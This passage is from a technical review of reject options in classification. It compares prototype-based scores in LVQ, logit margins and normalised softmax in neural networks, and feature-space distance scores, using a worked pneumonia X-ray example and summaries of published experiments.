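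With these two prototypes, boundary distance and probability rank any set of inputs, including these four, in the same order. The probability is 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is half of d− − d+, or four times the boundary distance. Each score ranks (−20, 0) above the ordinary X-ray and gives (1, 10) the same value as (1, 0). This happens because d− − d+ simplifies to 16 − 8x₁, where x₁ is the first measurement. The second measurement cancels out, so no value of it can trigger a rejection. As the first measurement falls, the probability approaches 1, much as softmax confidence does in the theorem by Hein and colleagues on ReLU networks. At (−20, 0) both Gaussians are practically zero, but one is e⁸⁸ times the other, and the class probability depends only on that ratio.

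RelSim behaves differently because it divides by d− + d+, which keeps growing with distance from the prototypes. It is low for the two remote inputs and the ambiguous one. The score −d+ also ranks the two remote inputs last, but it is the same for an X-ray at (2, 0), which is on the boundary, and one at (−2, 0), which is clearly on the "no pneumonia" side.

Rejecting remote inputs can be a mistake when the assumed model is correct. If the X-rays really came from these two Gaussians, the probabilities would be correct and Chow's rule would accept (−3, 0) before (1, 0), since the first is almost certainly free of pneumonia and the second has a 2% chance of it. RelSim reverses this order, scoring them 0.69 and 0.80. The case for RelSim is that an input at (−20, 0) would essentially never occur under the assumed model, so its arrival suggests that the model does not apply and that the model's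 probability of "about 1" means little.

### Telling an outlier from a borderline case

RelSim is 0.20 for the ambiguous X-ray and 0.18 for the one at (−20, 0). A doctor who receives both cannot tell from the scores that the first needs a second opinion and the second may need a new image. *Causes of Rejects in Prototype-based Classification* (Brinkrolf, Vaquet and colleagues, 2024) shows how to separate the two cases for a pair of classes.

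They start from the shape of the accepted region. For two prototypes and a threshold θ between 0 and 1, the inputs accepted with a given label fill a ball that contains the prototype. The ball meets the line through the two prototypes at

w+ + λ(w− − w+), with λ = (θ − 1 ± √(1 − θ²)) / 2θ

For θ = 0.5 in the X-ray example, the ball for "no pneumonia" has its centre at (−2, 0) and a radius of 3.46, so it runs from −5.46 to 1.46 along the first axis and is shifted away from the competing prototype. Boundary distance and RSLVQ probability would instead accept everything on one side of a line, however remote. But a low threshold can make the ball very large. At θ = 0.1 it runs from about −38 to 1.9 and includes the input at (−20, 0).

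Brinkrolf and colleagues then define the region "between the classes" as a double cone. Its tips are the two prototypes, and its widest part is a disc on the decision boundary with the same radius as the accepted balls. A rejected input inside the cone is a borderline case, and any other rejected input is an outlier. With θ = 0.5, the system accepts (1, 0) and rejects the other three. The input (1.8, 0) lies on the axis of the cone, so it is borderline. The input (−20, 0) lies behind its own prototype, outside the cone, so it is an outlier. The input (1, 10) is also an outlier, because it is 10 units from the axis and the cone's radius at that point along the axis is only 1.73. The test takes little computation, but the meaning of "between" is less clear with several neighbouring classes, and Brinkrolf and colleagues leave that case open.

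### The 2014 comparison

Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2014), in *Rejection Strategies for Learning Vector Quantization*, compared these scores on GLVQ, GMLVQ and RSLVQ models with one prototype per class. They used five data sets:

- two overlapping artificial clusters in two dimensions, with uniform noise added
- 2,310 small patches of outdoor photographs in seven classes
- 1,440 photographs of 20 objects, each rotated in steps of five degrees
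- 215 spectra of meat samples, to be sorted into high and low fat
- 306 patients who had had breast cancer surgery, with survival beyond five years as the label

Each experiment repeated ten-fold cross-validation ten times, for 100 runs. Ten-fold cross-validation splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. The comparison plots the average accuracy on accepted inputs as the threshold rises.

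They also tested a combined rule with two thresholds, which rejects an input that is too close to the boundary or too far from its nearest prototype. They searched every pair of thresholds to find the best one.

The score −d+ did poorly on every data set. RelSim and boundary distance improved accuracy in most cases. The true probabilities are known for the artificial clusters, so Chow's rule gives the best possible curve there. The curves for RelSim and boundary distance had nearly the same shape as that curve. The combination was the best option for nearly every model and data set. RelSim and boundary distance performed almost as well, except on the meat spectra with GLVQ and the surgery data with GLVQ and RSLVQ.

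The combination becomes a single score when one of its thresholds is turned off, so the best pair of thresholds can never do worse than boundary distance or −d+ on the data used for the search. Part of its lead over them therefore comes from the search, and a hospital that had to fix both thresholds in advance could expect a smaller lead.

Fischer gives a more qualified account of the artificial clusters, in which GLVQ fell short of the optimum because plain squared distance cannot represent clusters that are wider in one direction than in the other. With GMLVQ's learned metric, RelSim and boundary distance matched the optimum until about 25% of the inputs had been rejected. Beyond that, accuracy under RelSim dropped because it began to reject correctly classified inputs that were far from the prototypes. The X-ray at (−3, 0) would be one of these.

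Rejecting by RSLVQ's own probability and rejecting by the simple distances gave similar results on most of the data. Boundary distance did better on the rotated objects, which Fischer takes as a sign that RSLVQ's probability estimates were poor there. A further experiment compared RSLVQ with a Gaussian mixture model, which fits a separate Gaussian to the inputs of each class. On three of the four data sets, so many of the mixture model's probabilities were at or near their maximum that raising the threshold eventually rejected all the remaining inputs at once. Boundary distance produced no such large jumps in the share of inputs rejected.

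Rejection did little to improve either of these models on the surgery data. About a third of the patients belonged to the smaller class, and Fischer explains that LVQ models tend to represent only the larger class properly. As a result, errors on the smaller class were spread evenly across the range of scores, so raising the threshold rejected roughly equal proportions of correct and wrong predictions.

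*Efficient rejection strategies for prototype-based classification* (Fischer, Hammer and Wersing, 2015), the journal version of the work, adds a comparison with support vector machines, which classify using a boundary built from selected training examples. The support vector machines were usually more accurate at full coverage, and rejection narrowed the gap. They were also much larger, storing an average of 266 examples for the outdoor photographs, where the LVQ models had seven prototypes.

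All of these experiments used one threshold for the whole input space. RelSim always lies between 0 and 1, but the same value can mean different error rates around different prototypes, so a separate threshold for each prototype may be worth considering.

### The shortage of outliers

Fischer and colleagues suggest that −d+ may have done poorly because the data contained fewer outliers than ambiguous points. The experiment's design makes this likely, because cross-validation draws the test inputs from the same collection as the training inputs, with no new classes or equipment. Even the noise in the artificial clusters was present during training. Rejecting an unfamiliar input whose predicted label happens to be right also does not raise the accuracy among accepted inputs. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence about novelty rejection, though it is good evidence about ambiguity rejection.

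But a shortage of outliers may not be the whole explanation. GLVQ places prototypes where they separate the classes, which need not be where the data are. Fischer notes that such prototypes may not represent their class well, and distance to a badly placed prototype is a poor measure of novelty however many outliers there are. The results for the Gaussian mixture model, whose prototypes are the centres of their classes, are weak evidence for this explanation. −d+ beat boundary distance with that model on the artificial clusters, but this was its only win in eight combinations of model and data.

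Brinkrolf and colleagues tested RelSim with artificial outliers, using GMLVQ on measurements of 32 steroids from 147 patients with benign or malignant adrenal tumours. On the original data, low thresholds rejected only borderline cases, and accuracy rose with the number rejected. RelSim began to reject outliers at a threshold of about 0.7. Only the first few of these rejections raised accuracy, which suggests that this data set, too, has few real outliers.

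They then altered the data of patients whom the model had accepted. When they blended two patients' data from different classes in roughly equal parts, the model rejected 76% to 82% of cases as borderline and fewer than 0.2% as outliers. When they added strong random noise to five of the 32 measurements, it rejected 61% as outliers and 7% as borderline. RelSim therefore does respond to novelty, and the cone test sorts most rejections sensibly.

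Nearly a third of the patients with heavy noise were still accepted. The learned metric is a likely cause. When Brinkrolf and colleagues altered one measurement at a time, the effect on rejection depended on the weight that GMLVQ had learned for that measurement. Without the learned metric, noise in any measurement tended to produce an outlier. A metric that improves classification can therefore make novelty harder to detect in measurements with low weights. In the X-ray example, if training had given the second measurement a weight of zero, the input (1, 10) would have the same distances as (1, 0) and a RelSim of 0.80.

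More novel test data would not necessarily favour distance to a prototype, either. *Residual Community Prototypes Under-Reject Held-Out Malware Families in FCG-MFD* (2026) kept whole families of malicious software out of training and measured how well different scores separated them from known families. The model is of a different kind from LVQ, but the comparison is similar. The main prototype score had an AUROC of 0.53, hardly better than chance, and entropy had an AUROC of 0.61. Rejecting 95% of the unknown programs would also have meant rejecting 92% of the known ones with the prototype score and 71% with entropy, so neither would be much use in practice.

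Published comparisons for LVQ include little testing of novelty rejection on real unfamiliar data. Fischer expected distance to the nearest prototype to matter more when the data drift over time, but the 2014 experiments included no drift.

### Explaining a rejection

A rejected X-ray is more useful to a doctor if it comes with a reason. LVQ models make it easy to compute a counterfactual explanation, which is a small change to the input that would have led to a different outcome, such as "the system would have accepted this patient if the second measurement had been 8 units lower". In *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022) look for the accepted input that minimises the sum of the absolute changes to the measurements, which favours explanations that change only a few of them.

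With RelSim and a threshold of 0.5, the ambiguous X-ray at (1.8, 0) would become acceptable if its first measurement fell by 0.34. The remote X-ray at (1, 10) would need its first measurement to fall by 0.55 and its second by 7.55. The small change indicates that the ambiguous X-ray is borderline, and the large one suggests which of the remote X-ray's measurements is out of range. So a counterfactual can recover some information that a single RelSim value loses.

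The search is manageable for boundary distance and RelSim because these scores have a simple geometry. Boundary distance requires solving one linear program (an optimisation with a linear objective and linear constraints) per prototype and keeping the best solution. RelSim requires convex quadratic programs, which take somewhat longer but are still fast, and the search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. The probability score lacks this structure, so Artelt and colleagues either used a general-purpose solver or replaced the score's constraint with a convex approximation. The approximation guarantees an accepted input, but perhaps not the simplest one.

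They tested the method with GMLVQ on four data sets, three of them medical. On a breast cancer set with 30 measurements, explanations changed an average of 12.7 measurements for RelSim, 4.2 for boundary distance and 26.0 for the probability score. Using the nearest accepted training example as the explanation changed all 30.

Short explanations were not always the most informative. In a second test, Artelt and colleagues added noise to a random 30% of the measurements and selected the inputs that the model rejected as a result. Explanations for RelSim included between 96% and 100% of the altered measurements on the four data sets, while those for boundary distance included between 45% and 72%. The test does not penalize naming unaltered measurements, so an explanation that changes every measurement gets a perfect result. RelSim's figures are still notable on the wine and liver data, where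 its explanations in the first test changed fewer than half of the measurements.

Rejections by other classifiers can also be explained with counterfactuals. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) approximates any reject option near the input with a simpler model and derives the counterfactual from that model. These counterfactuals were simple but identified fewer of the relevant features than the approximating model did when used directly as the explanation. In *Even if*, Artelt and Hammer (2022) propose the opposite kind of explanation for any reject option, a change to the input that would *not* have prevented the rejection. LVQ has the advantage that explanations for RelSim and boundary distance can be calculated from the actual reject rule instead of an approximation. Artelt and colleagues measured only the length and content of the explanations and left a user study to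 future work, so it is still an open question whether such explanations help the people who receive them.

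## Rejecting by distance to the decision boundary in neural networks

In an LVQ model, distance to the boundary is easy to calculate because the prototypes fix the boundary's position. A deep network's boundary can curve through the input space in ways that no simple formula describes. But the network's last layer is linear, like a support vector machine, so distances are easy to calculate in the space of that layer's inputs.

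### From support vector machines to the last layer

A linear support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a hyperplane, which is a straight line when there are two measurements. It computes f(x) = w·x + b and predicts one class if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. Training maximises the gap between the hyperplane and the nearest training examples, while penalising examples that fall inside the gap or on the wrong side. The distance from an input to the hyperplane is |f(x)|/‖w‖. If w is (3, 4) and b is −5, an X-ray with measurements (3, 1) has f(x) = 8 and lies 8/5 = 1.6 units from the boundary. Multiplying w and b by ten would raise f(x) to 80 but leave the boundary and the distance unchanged.

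A hospital can rank predictions by distance, but it cannot compare a distance with Chow's threshold of 1 − c, which is a probability. Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, proposed training the SVM as usual and then fitting a sigmoid to its output:

p(pneumonia|x) = 1 / (1 + exp(A f(x) + B))

A classifier could instead be trained to output probabilities directly, but it would then no longer depend on only a few of the training examples. The instructions for Gist, an SVM program, call for fitting the sigmoid parameters A and B on examples not used to train the SVM. Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, later gave a fitting algorithm that provably converges and avoids numerical problems.

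When B is zero, the probability of the predicted class rises equally with distance on both sides of the boundary, so the two scores rank predictions identically. Otherwise, points at the same distance on opposite sides get different probabilities. With A = −2 and B = 0.5, an X-ray with f(x) = 1 has an 82% chance of showing pneumonia, while one with f(x) = −1 has a 92% chance of not showing it. With a threshold of 0.9, the classifier then accepts "pneumonia" when f(x) is at least 1.35 and "no pneumonia" when f(x) is at most −0.85.

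In a network's last layer, the logit of class j is a linear function of the feature vector φ, z_j = w_j·φ + b_j. Liang and colleagues carry the SVM idea over to this layer with two scores. One is the logit margin, the gap between the two largest logits. The other, the geometric margin, first divides each logit by the length of its class's weight vector:

geometric margin = largest d_j − second-largest d_j, where d_j = z_j / ‖w_j‖

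Here d_j is the signed distance from the feature vector to the hyperplane on which logit j is zero. Yann LeCun and others used the logit margin in 1989 to reject handwritten digits, as Liang and colleagues note.

The two margins rank predictions identically if all the weight vectors have the same length. If the lengths differ, the geometric margin can rank another class above the one the network predicts. For example, with logits of 6 and 4 and weight vectors of length 3 and 1, the network predicts the first class, but the signed distances are 2 and 4, so the second class ranks higher. The distance in feature space to the boundary between two classes is (z₁ − z₂)/‖w₁ − w₂‖, which neither margin matches exactly.

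*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) distinguishes the logit margin, a gap between outputs, from input-space distance, which is how far an input must move before its label changes. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) approximates this distance by dividing the logit gap by the length of its gradient. An input with a larger margin can therefore be closer to the boundary. For example, an X-ray with a margin of 4 is about 0.5 units from the boundary if the gap changes by 8 per unit, while one with a margin of 2 is about 2 units away if the gap changes by 1 per unit.

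A known bound on the slope makes a guarantee possible. If no logit gap can change by more than 8 per unit anywhere, a margin of 4 guarantees that no change smaller than 0.5 can flip the label. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews certificates of this kind. They guarantee only that the label is stable, and a wrong label can be stable too. The margin also doesn't protect against inputs far from the training data. In the theorem by Hein and colleagues, the gap between the top logit and the others, and therefore the margin, grows without limit with distance.

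### Why the scale of the logits matters

Let g_j be the gap between the top logit and the logit of another class j. If every logit is λ times its original value, softmax confidence is

1 / (1 + Σ exp(−λ g_j))

where the sum runs over all the other classes. The scale λ changes how much each gap counts, and this can change the order of two predictions.

| Logits | Logit margin | Confidence, logits halved | Confidence, original logits | Confidence, logits doubled |
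|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, −10 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 3, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

The first prediction has one close competitor, and the second has two that are further behind. At the original scale, the two competitors together have more probability than the single one, so the second prediction has lower softmax confidence. Doubling the logits reduces the probabilities of the more distant competitors proportionally more, which reverses the order. The order switches when λ passes about 1.39. The predicted labels, and therefore the accuracy, are the same at every scale. The margins double from 1 and 1.5 to 2 and 3, which preserves their order. With two classes there is only one gap, so softmax confidence and the logit margin always give the same order.

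Liang and colleagues prove that as the logits are multiplied by a larger factor λ, the ordering by softmax confidence approaches the ordering by logit margin, because the smallest gap between the top logit and the others dominates the sum. The same holds for entropy. They object that rescaling the logits alone can make a softmax score look better or worse, and that there is no standard scale between the extremes. But Chow's rule favours a scale that makes the softmax outputs equal to the true probabilities. A trained network may not be at that scale, and for many networks no such scale exists.

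The margin discards information about every class below the top two. Logits of 3, 2 and −10 have the same margin as logits of 3, 2 and 2, although softmax confidence is 0.73 for the first set and 0.58 for the second. If those probabilities are accurate, the first prediction is more likely to be correct, even though the margins are equal. Heng and Soh prove that the margin is an optimal score when softmax confidence is accurate at each input and nearly all the probability lies on the top two classes.

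Using the top logit alone would also avoid the softmax, but the top logit is sensitive to shifts shared by all of an input's logits. Adding 5 to every logit raises the top logit by 5 but leaves the margin and the softmax probabilities unchanged. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) uses the margin to cancel such shifts in a system that ranks candidate diagnoses for rare diseases. It also cautions that cancelling them does not by itself make the margin a good certainty score, and that only measurement can show whether it is one.

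### A demonstration with four classes

Liang and colleagues illustrated the effect of logit scale with four equally common classes in two dimensions. Each class is a round Gaussian cloud with a variance of 0.15 in each direction, centred at one of the four points (±0.71, ±0.71), so the best decision boundaries are the two axes. A linear classifier computes each logit as the dot product of the input and a class centre. They multiplied the logits by 0.1, 1, 2 and 4. As the factor rose, the risk-coverage curves for softmax confidence and entropy approached the curve for the margin, which gave a lower selective risk.

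Softmax confidence can rank two inputs in the wrong order even when the logit margin ranks them correctly. The point (0.05, 1.2) lies almost on a boundary, while (0.4, 0.4) lies well inside its class's quadrant but closer to the origin. With unscaled logits, their softmax confidences are 0.44 and 0.41, so the system would reject the second point first. But the true probabilities of a correct label are 0.62 and 0.96, so it should reject the first point first. The logit margins, 0.07 and 0.57, give that order. In this example, the logit margin is exactly √2 times the distance to the nearest boundary, and it equals the geometric margin because every weight vector has length 1.

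The comparison puts softmax confidence at a disadvantage that is easy to miss. For these Gaussians, multiplying the logits by 1/0.15, or about 6.7, before applying the softmax gives the true probabilities. At that scale softmax confidence follows Chow's rule, so the margin could beat it only by chance. All four factors tested were smaller. The demonstration is good evidence that the wrong scale makes softmax confidence worse, but not that the margin is better than a well-scaled softmax.

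Liang and colleagues then simulated a shift by moving each point at random. When they moved each coordinate by up to 0.5, most of the errors were still near the boundaries and the margin was still the best score. When they moved each coordinate by up to 2, the classes mixed thoroughly, many errors were deep inside the wrong quadrant, and the margin was no longer the best score at high coverage. They consider the second case less important because nobody would deploy a classifier that performed so badly, but it shows that the margin relies on a shift producing errors mainly near the boundary.

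### Tests on ordinary and shifted data

In their main experiments, Liang and colleagues used classifiers trained by others to compare scores on mixtures of ordinary and shifted data. The ImageNet tests combined 50,000 ordinary photographs, copies of them with 19 types of artificial corruption at medium severity, and 17,256 photographs of objects from classes not in ImageNet.

They compared the margins with softmax scores and with several scores designed to detect novel inputs. One of these is the distance between an input's logit vector and those of the nearest stored examples. Another, ViM, measures how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions in which ordinary data vary. The table gives the AURC, multiplied by 100, for EVA, a classifier with 88.8% accuracy on ordinary photographs.

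| Score | Ordinary only | Ordinary and corrupted | Ordinary and new classes | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 2.39 | 4.77 | 11.7 | 5.43 |
| Geometric margin | 2.43 | 4.78 | 11.6 | 5.43 |
| Softmax confidence | 3.38 | 5.93 | 12.6 | 6.56 |
| Nearest neighbours | 4.58 | 6.78 | 10.8 | 7.16 |
| ViM | 8.31 | 10.4 | 13.4 | 10.7 |

The margins did best on three of the four mixtures, and nearest neighbours did best when the only shift was new classes. The last column mostly measures performance on corruption, because corrupted photographs make up 93% of the full mixture and new classes less than 2%. The top logit alone scored 8.33 on the full mixture, worse than softmax confidence.

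The differences were much larger among the most certain predictions. Averaged over coverages of up to 10% on the full mixture, the selective risk was 0.34% for the logit margin, 1.24% for nearest neighbours and 5.21% for softmax confidence. On only the ordinary photographs and new classes, they were 1.04%, 1.18% and 13.1%, respectively. A hospital that automated only its easiest cases would therefore have gained far more from the margin than one would expect from the AURC.

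On the full mixture, the logit margin scored better than softmax confidence with ConvNeXt (8.88 against 9.26, where lower is better) and ResNeXt (10.2 against 11.0), but slightly worse with VOLO (10.6 against 10.5). At coverages of up to 10%, the margin had the lower risk even with VOLO, at 0.68% against 1.86%.

Two tests used natural shifts. In iWildCam, a classifier identifies animals in photographs from cameras at new locations, and in Amazon, a classifier predicts star ratings for reviews by new users. On the mixtures of ordinary and shifted data, the AURC on iWildCam was 10.0 for the logit margin and 10.1 for softmax confidence, and on Amazon it was 14.2 for the margin and 14.0 for softmax confidence. Among the most certain tenth of the iWildCam predictions, softmax confidence had a lower average risk, 1.38% against 1.84%. So the margin's advantage at low coverage, which Liang and colleagues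 emphasise, did not appear in every task.

They also tested SelectiveNet, a network trained with a separate output for accepting or rejecting. They computed every score from the same trained network to keep the comparison fair. The logit margin matched SelectiveNet's own score on the small images of CIFAR-10 and beat it on ImageNet, where softmax confidence did about as well as the margin.

A further experiment shows why a score that detects novel images well can still give poor selective risk. On a mixture of ordinary ImageNet photographs and images from new classes, ViM separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.944, against 0.765 for the logit margin. But on the ordinary photographs, ViM was worse than the margin at separating EVA's correct predictions from its errors. As the threshold rose, ViM rejected many correct predictions and its selective risk increased, while the margin's decreased.

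Liang and colleagues wanted methods that work without the training set, so they fitted the nearest-neighbour score and ViM to only about five ordinary test images per class. Both scores might do better with more data, although the nearest-neighbour results use the best-performing number of neighbours. They also evaluated only how the scores order predictions and left the choice of threshold to future work.

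### Repairing softmax confidence by normalising the logits

Cattelan and Silva looked for the best score that can be computed from the logits of an existing classifier. Their starting point was the puzzle of accurate networks, such as EfficientNet-V2-XL, whose softmax confidence is bad at identifying their own errors. The score they recommend subtracts the mean logit m from every logit, divides by the p-norm of the result, and takes the largest value:

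score = (z₁ − m) / (Σ |z_j − m|^p)^(1/p)

Here z₁ is the top logit, and p is a number chosen on held-out data. A larger p gives the largest logits more influence on the norm. Take a classifier with 1,000 classes and two predictions in which 998 of the logits are close to zero:

| Top two logits | Softmax confidence | Logit margin | Normalised score, p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 2 | 0.29 | 4 | 0.999 |
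| 10 and 9.5 | 0.61 | 0.5 | 0.89 |

The first prediction has one class clearly ahead, but the 998 implausible classes together hold 71% of the probability, so softmax confidence ranks it below the near-tie. Logits close to zero add almost nothing to the p-norm, so the normalised score ranks the first prediction higher, as the margin does.

Unlike the margin, the normalised score depends on the ratios between the centred logits, much as RelSim depends on the ratio of two distances. Doubling the logits of a single input doubles its margin but leaves its normalised score unchanged. This makes the method useless with two classes, because the centred logits are then equal and opposite, and the score is 2^(−1/p) for every input.

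Cattelan and Silva tested the method on 84 ImageNet classifiers, using 5,000 photographs to choose p and 45,000 to measure the results. They measured normalised AURC, which is 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for a random one. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, it was 0.44 for softmax confidence, 0.19 for the logit margin and 0.17 for the new score. This network could not reach a 2% error rate at any coverage with softmax confidence, but it could at 55% coverage with the new score.

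The new score clearly improved 58 of the 84 classifiers. For the other 26, softmax confidence was about as good as any alternative. On the older network VGG16 it was better, at 0.184 against 0.205 for the margin and 0.202 for the normalised score. Cattelan and Silva therefore recommend checking on held-out data whether normalisation helps and keeping softmax confidence if it doesn't. With that safeguard, the normalised score reduced normalised AURC by an average of 0.069 over all 84 classifiers, and the margin reduced it by 0.055. Temperature scaling reduced it by 0.058 when they chose the temperature to minimise AURC, but by only 0.037 when they chose it in the usual way, to improve the probabilities.

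Cattelan and Silva chose p from the whole numbers 0 to 10, and fewer than 500 labelled photographs were enough to get nearly the best result. Fixing p at 5 or 6 for every classifier worked almost as well. After the repair, a classifier's accuracy almost completely determined its AURC, so there was no longer a trade-off between choosing an accurate network and choosing one that abstained on the right inputs.

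They had expected the method to work by correcting overconfidence, but the networks that benefited tended to be underconfident, with too much probability spread over implausible classes. They suspected that training methods that soften the labels caused this underconfidence.

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, tested label smoothing, which replaces a target of 100% for the correct class with a slightly lower figure and divides the remainder among all the classes. They trained image classifiers from scratch, varying only the amount of smoothing, and found that more smoothing made rejection worse even where it improved accuracy. With a maximum error rate of 1% on ImageNet, every network trained with smoothing had a coverage close to zero.

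Xia and colleagues explain that, compared with ordinary training, smoothing lowers the top logit more when the prediction has a higher true probability of being correct. Among predictions with equal softmax confidence, the wrong ones therefore end up with higher top logits. For a given softmax confidence, the normalised score tends to be lower when the top logit is higher, so normalisation reverses the damage. In networks trained without smoothing, they found no such difference between correct and wrong predictions, and normalisation had little effect.

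This may also explain part of the margin's lead in the tests by Liang and colleagues. Their ImageNet classifiers came from timm, a public library. According to Xia and colleagues, its training recipes are designed to maximize accuracy. Such recipes often include label smoothing.

### Does the repair survive a shift?

Smoothing does more harm on shifted data. Xia and colleagues mixed ordinary photographs with sketches of the same classes and accepted the 10% of predictions with the highest softmax confidence. Without smoothing, the network was wrong on 1.2% of the accepted photographs and 6.4% of the accepted sketches. With a smoothing level of 0.1, these error rates rose to 2.3% and 17.8%, and the network accepted more sketches.

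Normalisation still helps when the images change. In a 2023 workshop paper, *On selective classification under distribution shift*, Cattelan and Silva reported that methods which improved the ordering on ordinary ImageNet photographs gave similar gains on shifted ones. In their full paper, they chose p on ordinary photographs and kept it fixed when testing on artificially corrupted images and on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers had collected by repeating the original procedure. Both tests involved covariate shift, and neither included new classes.

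To regain its ordinary accuracy on moderately corrupted images, ResNet-50 had to cut coverage to 52% with softmax confidence, but only to 59% with the normalised score. On ImageNetV2, coverage was 76% with softmax confidence and 79% with the normalised score. All of these figures assume a threshold fitted to the shifted images, so the gain comes from how the normalised score ranks the images.

Even after the repair, every classifier ordered its predictions less well on ImageNetV2. Cattelan and Silva attribute this to the fall in accuracy, since less accurate classifiers also order their predictions less well on ordinary data. The relationship between accuracy and normalised AURC was much the same with and without the shift.

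## Rejecting by distance in a network's feature space

The logits reflect only the information in the feature vector that the last layer uses to tell the known classes apart. A distance score compares the feature vector itself with feature vectors from the training data, much as an LVQ model compares an input with its prototypes. The result again depends on which distances the score compares.

### Distances to means, neighbours and classes

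The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's feature vector φ is from the nearest class mean. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, average the training feature vectors of each class c to get its mean μ_c. They also estimate a single covariance matrix Σ, which describes how feature vectors spread around their class means. The score is

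score = −min over c of (φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_c)

This has the same form as the distance in GMLVQ, with Σ⁻¹ in place of the learned matrix Λ. It gives the most weight to directions in which the training data vary least. Suppose two features vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25. A feature vector 2 units from the mean along the first feature has a squared distance of 4/4 = 1, and one 2 units from the mean along the second has 4/0.25 = 16.

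If the feature vectors of each class are Gaussian, with the same covariance for every class, the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form, with logits linear in φ. Lee and colleagues therefore expected the features of each class in a trained network to be roughly Gaussian, and they found that labelling images by the nearest class mean was about as accurate as the softmax. But the same model gives two very different certainty scores. Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between the squared distances to the class means, while the Mahalanobis score is the smallest of those distances, the counterpart of −d+, which did badly in the LVQ tests.

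Lee and colleagues designed the score to detect unfamiliar inputs. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, the score distinguished CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 89.9% for softmax confidence. Adding distances from earlier layers and a small adjustment to each input raised the score's AUROC to 99.1%.

The k-nearest-neighbour score is minus the distance from φ to the kth closest training feature vector. It doesn't assume any particular shape for the classes, but the system has to store the training feature vectors and search them for every input.

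Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compare two distances instead. They first discard the training examples of each class that lie in its sparsest regions, since these may be outliers. Let d+ now be the plain distance from the input to the nearest remaining example of the *predicted* class, and d− the distance to the nearest remaining example of any other class. The Trust Score is the ratio

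t = d− / d+

Dividing the top and bottom of the RelSim formula by d+ gives RelSim = (t − 1)/(t + 1), which always rises with t. The Trust Score therefore ranks inputs as RelSim would if it used many stored examples instead of a few prototypes. The LVQ versions use squared distances, which replaces t with t² and leaves the order unchanged. The X-ray at (1, 0) in the LVQ example is 1 unit from its own prototype and 3 units from the other, so t = 3, t² = 9 and RelSim = (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.80.

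An LVQ model always predicts the label of the nearest prototype, so its ratio cannot fall below 1, but a network can predict a label other than the nearest example's. If a network labelled the same X-ray "pneumonia", t would be 1/3 and the RelSim would be −0.80. The Trust Score therefore measures how strongly a nearest-neighbour classifier agrees with the network.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, given enough data and well-behaved classes, a high Trust Score means the classifier has picked the most likely class, and a low score means it hasn't. The most likely class can still be wrong. If an X-ray has a 55% chance of showing pneumonia, "pneumonia" is the best possible label but has a 45% chance of being wrong.

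The filtering step can need an enormous amount of data. One term in the bound on its error shrinks as n^(−1/(2D)), where n is the number of examples and D is the number of features. Halving that term takes 16 times as many examples with two features and about a trillion times as many with 20. Fewer examples are needed if the data lie close to a surface with fewer dimensions, because the surface's dimension then replaces D.

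On five benchmark data sets of low or medium dimension, the Trust Score identified correct and wrong predictions better than the classifiers' own confidence did, although its advantage shrank as the classifiers became more accurate. It gave little or no improvement on images of digits and small photographs, and Jiang and colleagues call the CIFAR-100 experiment essentially a negative result.

### A familiar input can still get the wrong label

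The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores measure how familiar an input is, not whether the prediction is right. An ambiguous X-ray can still look familiar. An X-ray from a portable scanner may clearly show pneumonia but have an unusual feature vector because of its grain, and rejecting it lowers coverage without preventing an error.

*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) ranks directions in feature space by how much the training data vary along them. Leaving out the nine directions with the most variation did not reduce the Mahalanobis score's ability to detect unfamiliar inputs. The remaining directions may be of little use for classification, so being unusual along them need not affect an input's label.

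Distance can fail as a measure of familiarity too. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, so their feature vectors overlapped, and the Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. With ImageNet networks, restricting the score to the most useful directions in feature space raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But choosing those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best choice for one set of images made the score worse on others.

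On medical images, *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that feature-based scores were better than confidence scores at detecting unfamiliar inputs but worse at detecting wrong predictions. Rejecting inputs by their feature-based scores could therefore make the remaining predictions less accurate.

Plain distance can perform very badly in large tests on shifted photographs. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, measured how well scores separated correct predictions from wrong ones under 77 shifts of ImageNet. For ViT-B/16, the average AUROC was 0.854 for softmax confidence, 0.494 for nearest neighbours and 0.423 for the Mahalanobis score. A value below 0.5 means wrong predictions tended to be closer to the training data than correct ones. The Trust Score, which compares classes, reached 0.826. The Mahalanobis score depends heavily on the network, since it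 reached 0.807 with ConvNeXt-B, though this was still below softmax confidence at 0.853.

### Comparing correct predictions with wrong ones

A distance-based method can take correctness into account by storing examples the classifier labelled correctly separately from those it got wrong. Heng and Soh (ICLR 2026) derive this approach from the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

The ideal score is the ratio p_c(x)/p_w(x), where p_c is the density of inputs the classifier gets right and p_w is the density of inputs it gets wrong. Among all rules that reject the same share of correct predictions, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong ones.

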